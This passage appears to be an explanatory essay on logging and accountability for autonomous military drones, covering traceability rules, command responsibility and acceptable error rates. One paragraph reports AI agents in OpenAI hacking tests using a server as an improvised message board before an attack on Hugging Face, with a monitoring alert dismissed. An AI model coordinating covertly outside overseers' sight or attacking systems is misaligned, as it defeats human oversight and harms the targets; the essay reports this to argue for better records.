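Military rules cover traceability in general terms. Under the "traceable" principle, one of the AI principles the US Defense Department adopted in 2020, methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable, and staff should understand the technology. Directive 3000.09 applies these principles to weapons. The principles mostly concern how developers build a system, and neither text lists what a drone must record each time it reads an order. Civil aviation rules are much more specific and list dozens of measurements that an airliner's flight recorder must capture. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

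An approving authority could close this gap by approving only systems that record items like those listed above. Without that requirement, the contractor decides what to record and will probably choose what its engineers need to fix bugs.

The log matters to a commander because responsibility depends heavily on what people knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under their command if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. A drone can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't fit a misread order directly. But a court or a disciplinary board examining the commander's own conduct would ask similar questions about what the commander knew. The records could point in several directions:

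| What the records contain | Where the inquiry turns |
|---|---|
| The screen showed a patrol and the officer confirmed it | The officer's decision, and how much time they had |
| The officer confirmed a circle and the aircraft flew a line | The flight software and its maker |
| The system acted without asking for confirmation | Whoever approved that arrangement, and on what test evidence |
| Several earlier patrols on the same order, and reports of them to the commander | The commander who kept using the system |

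A good log makes the situation in the last row more likely. If a unit gives the order 30 times a day and the drone patrols in 0.8% of runs, the log will contain about seven patrols after a month. A commander who receives those reports knows about the problem, and a commander who never has the log read may have to explain why nobody read it.

The same issue arose for OpenAI's managers. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI repaired a security fault in early July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It reported that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company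 missed and failed to act on several warnings. That judgment depends on dated records of who saw which alert.

A record of the officer's click can also unfairly shift blame to the officer. If the officer was directing forty vehicles and confirmed the bridge plan after a second and a half, the log should include the other plans waiting on the screen. The commander or designer who gave one person forty vehicles would then have to answer for that decision.

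Investigators should also compare how often the model misreads the order with the rate that the approving authority accepted. Suppose new runs show that the model patrols in 0.8% of cases. If the authority had accepted a rate of up to 1%, the collision came from a risk it knowingly took, and the inquiry should examine that decision. If the authority had accepted only 1 in 10,000, the model misread the order 80 times as often as allowed, and investigators should check whether the tests were poor or the software had changed.

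The unit, the contractor and the approving authority all have an interest in what an investigation finds. Similarly, OpenAI chose which transcripts METR received and could remove confidential material from METR's report. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming, and METR stands by its conclusions. For a weapon, an inspector outside the chain of command could hold a copy of the full log from the start, so that no party to the incident selects the evidence.
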